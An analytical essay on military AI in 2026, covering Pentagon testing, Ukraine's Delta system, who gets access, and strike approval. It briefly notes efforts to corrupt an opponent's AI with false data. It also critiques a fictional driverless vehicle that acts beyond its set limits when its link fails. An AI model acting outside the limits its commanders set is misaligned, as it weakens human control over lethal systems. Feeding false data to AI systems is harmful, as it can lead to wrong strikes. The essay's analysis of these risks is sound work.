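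Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, views the reorganisation more favourably, saying that moving the office under the Pentagon's technology chief had helped it work more quickly, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The March request for proposals for a test system, named Mystic Depot, also shows that officials know what is missing, although the request does not itself provide any testing. The system would have to test new models as companies release them, and its benchmarks would have to work at the secret and top-secret levels and resist gaming, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*.

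The critics have the stronger case on the test office's capacity, because their evidence includes figures for posts, programmes and missed deadlines. They have not shown that the cuts caused any particular system to fail, but this is only mildly reassuring, since a smaller office would also find fewer failures.

Some reforms would make testing faster and better. In December 2025, GAO auditors made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies, including involving testers earlier and getting continuous input from users. GAO says the Pentagon fully agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026.

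### The argument for fielding early

Delaying a system for testing can do harm that does not appear in the test report. Soldiers who lack a useful system may die while testers refine their study, and the enemy changes tactics in the meantime. Frequent software updates make the problem worse. If a trial takes six months and the company replaces its model every three, the results describe a model that nobody uses any more.

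Steckler's example of a slow programme is the Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that first flew a year after the 2012 contract but was not ready for operations until 2019. The Navy decided to give it up in 2024. Ukraine, by contrast, has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that troops do not worry about failures: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

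Use in war also exposes a system to conditions its testers did not foresee. American drones did badly in Ukraine at first, and some companies improved theirs by developing and testing them at the front. Switchblade, an attack drone that the Pentagon bought relatively quickly, performed poorly there because its early tests had not prepared it for such heavy jamming, but better tests could have found that fault sooner.

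The argument is strongest for cheap equipment whose failures are obvious and mostly harm the mission. A pilot whose drone misses a truck sees the miss at once and can try another model the next day. Steckler accepts that the argument does not extend to highly autonomous systems, where failure has worse consequences, and argues that the Pentagon should modernise its testing instead of cutting it drastically.

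It also fits targeting software poorly, even when a person approves every strike, because users cannot "simply stop using" a system whose errors they do not see. A targeting cell that accepts a wrong label may not learn of the mistake for weeks, if ever, and the people harmed may be civilians who had no say in the experiment.

A military can still learn a lot from early fielding if it sets up a comparison beforehand. Suppose 20 similar battalions want a new planning tool and the Army can equip only ten this year. It could choose the ten by lottery, give all 20 the same exercises every three months, and compare their plans, errors and workload. The first ten would get the tool without waiting for a long study, and the other ten would show how well units do without it. Before the lottery, the Army would have to decide how high the error rate could get before it switched the tool off.

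Kane and Chaudhry would also save time by granting provisional security approval to models that change often and then monitoring them continuously, because a review of one fixed version is soon out of date. They would not relax the separate test of whether a model does its job. A staff could then try a new model on old data within days, while the targeting cell waited until tests against human analysts had shown that it did its job.

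## Should every soldier have access, or only trained specialists?

Once a system has passed its trials, a force has to decide who gets an account and what each account allows. An account may let a soldier read a shared map, add reports to it, ask AI for advice or approve a strike. Supporters of wide access mostly want more people to read and report, while critics worry most about who acts on AI advice and who approves strikes.

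### How Ukraine's Delta works

Delta is a digital map that Ukrainian forces share, with applications for drone video, planning, chat and supply. Volunteers began it after the fighting of 2014. It had about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022 and now has more than 200,000, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *«دلتا»... «العين الرقمية» لأوكرانيا في حربها التكنولوجية مع روسيا*, which summarises a Le Monde investigation, puts the number at about 250,000. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered its use at every level, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*.

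James Andreasen describes a typical case in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. He is a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American group assisting Ukraine. An operator has thirty live drone videos on one screen, and an AI program called Avengers flags a probable vehicle in one of them. A person checks the picture, labels the object and publishes it to the map with the time, the image and the name of whoever reported it. Authorised crews nearby can open the picture and message that person directly. If the local commander already has authority to attack, a crew can strike without asking a distant headquarters.

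In the example of the vehicle in the wood, the captain saw only a red symbol. A captain using Delta could have opened the picture and asked the private about the crane.

In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a battalion chief of staff says artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to fire on a reported position and now needs three to five, which gives a moving target much less time to get away.

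### The case for wide access

The people nearest the fighting usually have the newest information. In Ukraine, units from brigades down to squads now also handle artillery and drone strikes and local air defence, which higher headquarters traditionally controlled, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A squad that has to shoot down drones, for example, needs to know which ones are friendly.

Western doctrine already expects junior leaders to make many decisions. Under an approach called mission command, the commander's intent sets out the purpose of an operation, the general method and the desired result, and subordinates work out the details. If the intent is to keep the enemy off a bridge until noon, a captain can abandon one trench for a better one without asking. The American, British, Australian, New Zealand and Canadian armies profess this approach, as do NATO's commands, though *Meaningful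 Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that they practise it differently.

Delegation matters most when communications fail. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, by the historian Roger McDermott, describes how the Russian officer Aleksandr Svechin withdrew a regiment at night in 1915 with communications disrupted. His battalion commanders largely ran the withdrawal themselves, and the regiment reached its new line in good order.

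Access to Delta only partly solves the problem of failed communications, because Delta itself needs a connection. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (2024) reports that Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, which protects the data from Russian strikes but causes problems where the internet is poor. The argument from delegation therefore supports storing a recent copy of the map on each soldier's device as well as giving the soldier an account.

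Soldiers still need to share information when their access is restricted. In Delta's new supply module, they order equipment and track its delivery, which they previously did through scattered chat messages and phone calls. The module, still a pilot, handled more than 10,000 orders in six weeks, according to UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje*. If a commander refuses soldiers accounts for security reasons, they may share the same information on ordinary phones, where nobody can log or protect it.

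Ukrainians using Delta did well in two exercises in Europe, but the results don't show how much Delta helped. In Germany, a platoon-sized Ukrainian group stopped an American armoured brigade, according to Andreasen. In Estonia in 2025, about ten Ukrainians "hit" 17 vehicles and 30 other targets in half a day, according to Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони. Как цифровизация и ИИ изменили войну в Украине*. The Ukrainians also had years of experience with drones, and a participant recalled that the NATO troops in Estonia had moved around and pitched tents without any concealment. To measure Delta's contribution, the organisers would have to run the same crews with and without it.

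### Problems with Delta

Early versions of Delta's map filled up with inaccurate entries because nobody verified them well enough, so commanders could not tell which enemy vehicles were really there. Delta now attaches evidence and a name to each object, but troops add more than 8 million objects a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). If 1% are wrong, the map gains more than 80,000 errors a month.

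People still need to watch the video that Avengers processes, because it identifies only 70% of the visible enemy vehicles and equipment, according to ministry figures that Andreasen cites. Andreasen wants units to practise with old tracks, duplicate reports, decoys, stolen accounts and a lost connection to the cloud.

Rewards may also affect the data. Drone units earn points for confirmed strikes logged in Delta and can exchange the points for equipment. This encourages crews to file reports, but they might also choose targets that earn points over others that matter more. Confirmed strikes rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, since Delta replaced two paper forms for drone units early that year.

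In a 2024 survey of about 10,000 soldiers, the most common request was for a convenient and secure way to communicate, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *DELTA in top-3 most popular combat system in Ukraine* (2024). Half of the respondents used some combat software daily to learn about the enemy. The ministry ran the survey in a military phone app, so it probably missed many of the soldiers who use software least.

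### The case for restricting access

Every account is a possible way in for the enemy. Suppose the enemy breaks into one account in 10,000 each month. That would be 20 accounts a month with 200,000 users, but only one every five months if access were limited to 2,000 specialists. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of restricting access, because a specialist's account probably gives access to more secrets than a driver's. Delta reduces the risk by giving users different permissions, requiring a second proof of identity and letting administrators wipe a lost device.

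The American analyst Rob Lee told Radio Svoboda that even junior Ukrainian commanders can use Delta, with some limits, while the US Army gives such information to a narrower group for fear of leaks. Lee calls Delta a compromise between security and effectiveness that has worked in Ukraine's conditions. Those conditions include a war on its own territory, where a late warning can do more harm than a leak. A force preparing a surprise landing might reasonably restrict access more. American practice is also changing, as the Marine Corps's wider Maven licence shows.

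An enemy may also try to corrupt the data. According to Steckler, China is reportedly training soldiers to feed false data to an opponent's AI. If more people report what they see, the enemy has more chances to get a plywood decoy recorded as a real vehicle, but more witnesses can also identify it as a decoy.

Giving every soldier access would also require more training. Teaching 200,000 people to read a symbol's age is feasible, but teaching them all to judge a doubtful thermal image would take far longer, and their judgement would still vary. According to Andreasen, experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the last seconds of an attack by hand because they hit more often than the automatic tracking does. They can see when the tracker has locked onto the wrong thing, which a new pilot may not notice.

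Responsibility can also become unclear. An article on The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI model recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander has never met the analysts who prepared the target and cannot fully audit the model. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard the commander must meet.

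This is a good reason not to give a corporal the same access. But the commander in the article is already senior and has a lawyer at hand, so restricting access would not solve the problem. Whoever approves the strike needs a written rule on what to check and when to refuse.

### When a general can watch a squad

Wide access also lets senior commanders see what small units are doing. A brigade commander can now watch live drone video of events that once only a company or platoon commander who was there could see. McDermott warns that this creates an illusion of control. A map symbol shows where a company is, but not that its leader hasn't slept for 48 hours or that two platoons have lost their best sergeants.

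Svechin had a similar problem with slower technology. Headquarters ordered his regiment to stay forward, but the order arrived hours after the regiment had begun to withdraw. The division sent a reprimand, although its commander later admitted approving of what Svechin had done. A faster network would have delivered the order sooner, but headquarters might still have misjudged the situation.

Senior commanders also have too little time to direct squads well. If a brigade commander gives each of 100 squads one minute in turn, each squad gets attention only once every 100 minutes. Constant video and radio traffic can also reveal a headquarters to the enemy. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that commanders should lead by intent partly for this reason.

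An AI adviser could also centralise decisions if a commander came to trust it more than their staff. A second article on The Cove imagines a program that has trained with a battlegroup commander for years. If its advice conflicted with that of an intelligence officer the commander had known for only a few weeks, the commander might follow the program's advice, and the staff would gradually lose influence.

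These are arguments and historical examples, and nobody has measured how often such software leads senior commanders to bypass the levels below them. A force could find out by logging every order that skips a level. It could also limit what senior users see by default. For example, a division commander's screen might show companies, with squad video available on request.

Warnings should still be able to skip levels of command. If a division sees friendly shells heading for a squad, it should tell the squad at once. But an order to move to a different house should normally go through the company commander, who may know that the house is full of wounded.

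### Meaningful Human Command

Hepworth and colleagues apply mission command to machines. Many governments want "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The researchers define this control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and object that it relies on a communications link the enemy can jam and slows down a machine whose advantage is speed. Under their alternative, Meaningful Human Command, a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to carry out the task.

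In a fictional example, a driverless vehicle is evacuating an unconscious soldier. It proposes a fast route in the open, a partly hidden route and a slow, well-hidden route. The commander chooses the partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour adds more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way around it adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway because doing so fits the intent of saving the soldier and staying hidden. The commander receives the message later and approves.

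The detour adds just under three minutes to a 40-minute drive, and the limit is two, so the decision seems sensible. But the machine gained this freedom because its link failed, and an enemy can cause that with a jammer. If an armed drone has orders to ask before attacking a new target, losing its link should not let it attack without asking. The proposal therefore needs some limits that a machine can exceed when nobody answers, such as extra travel time, and others that it can never exceed, such as the list of permitted targets.

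The evidence for the proposal is also weak. In 2020, Robert Bunker judged that four principles of mission command, including shared understanding and disciplined initiative, applied only partly to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "yes", with qualifications for two, but keep his "no" for mutual trust because a machine cannot trust its commander. They support the changes mainly with a story in which they decided what the machine would do, and they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to define or measure a machine's understanding. A better test would put the vehicle through hundreds of simulated journeys with failing links and compare its choices with those of experienced commanders.

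Accountability also needs more work. The proposal keeps ultimate authority with the commander but makes the whole unit accountable. If the vehicle drove into a minefield, investigators might blame the commander who set its limits, the people who certified it or the staff who failed to mark the mines. Before the journey, the unit should name one person responsible for the vehicle's orders.

If machines take orders in this way, more soldiers will need to learn to command. The officer in the story weighs delay, exposure and the risk of a breakdown before choosing a route. A private needs only a simpler version of this skill to send a robot to fetch water, but needs much the same skill as the officer to send one into a defended village.

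### Less data on the screen, or less access?

Matei and Reed, writing for the US Army War College, would give each level a different amount of information. AI would first condense raw video and reports into linked records, then distil those records into the few facts that answer questions the commander has set in advance. Instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander might receive one message saying that the main supply road is blocked and recommending another within four hours.

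Their reasoning draws on research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. The evidence for their own design is weaker. Their scene of a Ukrainian officer with an uncluttered screen is fictional. They also cite a simulation by West Point students in which AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. That is a useful gain in speed, but they do not report whether the decisions were better.

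They also propose tracking trust by how often users adopt the software's recommendations. This would reward units that accept recommendations without checking them, as counting accepted labels would.

Matei and Reed cite Delta as support for their approach, but by Andreasen's account its users can see much more than a distilled message. Crews can open the picture behind a symbol, read its history and contact the person who reported it. Similar access would help with the supply road, because the message doesn't show whether anyone has seen the alternative road today. Commanders who can open the 40 updates can check this themselves instead of having to trust the message or ask someone else.

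A force can combine the advantages of both designs by setting what the screen shows separately from what the user's account gives access to. A squad leader's screen can show one arrow and a warning, and the squad leader can still open the evidence during a quiet moment.

### Chinese and Taiwanese views

CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), an American review of Chinese military writing, found that most writers expected people to remain in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. Many were influenced by the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars.

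Relying more on machines at lower levels is different from giving every soldier access. A soldier beside a largely autonomous weapon might have less influence over it than a Ukrainian drone pilot has over a drone. There is some logic to this reliance, because decisions are fastest at lower levels. However, the risk there is not always small, since those decisions can kill the wrong person within seconds.

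A more recent article in the Chinese military's newspaper is more cautious about AI in command. It says AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment" and suggests using it for data analysis, simulation and planning, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Neither source shows how Chinese units use AI in practice.

*淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* (張), an article on Chinese wargaming in Taiwan's naval journal, recommends putting AI decision aids inside a mission-command structure to help commanders under extreme pressure. It also recommends corrupting the data that Chinese AI uses. A force that plans to do this should expect its opponent to do the same.

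### Three ways to share out the functions

A force could give every user every function, keep all AI functions for specialists, or grade access by the task, the harm an error could do and the user's qualifications. Delta is closer to graded access than its number of users suggests. Many people can read the map, but their permissions differ. Commanders planning attacks will be the first to test SPECTR, a new chatbot that answers questions using Delta's data.

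The table shows one way in which each arrangement can fail.

| Task | Every function for everyone | Specialists only | Graded access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A soldier detains someone because of a translation error | A patrol cannot ask a villager about mines | A simple conversation turns serious with no interpreter nearby |
| Route planning | Sixty drivers choose the same road | A driver at a broken bridge waits for a new route | Several small convoys, each within the rules, block a road |
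| Target recognition | Guesses spread across the map as facts | Specialists cannot check all the video | Reports wait because no qualified person is free |
| Strike approval | Someone attacks without knowing who else is nearby | The target leaves before a distant cell answers | A wrong record sends a dangerous case to the quick process |

**Translation** should be open to almost everyone. Andreasen reports that Ukrainian soldiers already use general-purpose AI to translate. A mistranslation in a repair manual is usually easy to notice, but a patrol may not notice that the software dropped the word "not" from a villager's answer, and may walk into a minefield as a result. Soldiers should repeat important questions in different words and, if they can reach a human interpreter, call one before detaining anyone.

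**Route planning** works well for a single vehicle but less well when many drivers use it at once. If 60 drivers choose the same fast road and its bridge can take one vehicle every 30 seconds, the last driver waits about half an hour. Under graded access, a driver could change the route of one vehicle, while a movement officer would have to approve convoys of more than ten. Six convoys of ten would not need approval and could still cause the same jam, so the software also has to count the vehicles already heading for the bridge, though it will miss those that have lost their connection.

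**Target recognition** involves too much material for specialists to handle alone. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. If each lasts 20 minutes, that makes 25,000 hours, and watching it all would take more than 3,000 people, each viewing one stream at a time for eight hours a day. Soldiers near the target should therefore be able to report what they see, with a picture and a "can't tell" button. Their reports should appear on the map at once, marked as unconfirmed, so that others can take cover.

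A qualified person should confirm an AI-generated label before anyone uses it to justify a strike. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that run on small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. A label from a soldier's tablet therefore needs this check more than one from a large model at headquarters. But if reports pile up, tired staff may start to treat unconfirmed labels as confirmed.

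**Strike approval** needs the tightest limits, but the approver doesn't have to be senior or far away. A qualified company commander could approve an attack on an enemy gun in an open field within the company's own area. Attacks on buildings, people whose status is unclear, or targets supplied by another country's software would need a second person's approval. The first article on The Cove proposes a similar "second pair of eyes" rule, with a maximum delay for the check.

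Such a rule fails if the system sorts cases using the same data that may be wrong. At Minab, if the officials' account is right, the database listed a school as a military site. Software that used that record to estimate the risk to civilians might have put the strike in the quick category. The sorting should use facts that people can check without the record. For example, every planned strike on a building could require a second person and a recent picture, whatever the database records about who is inside.
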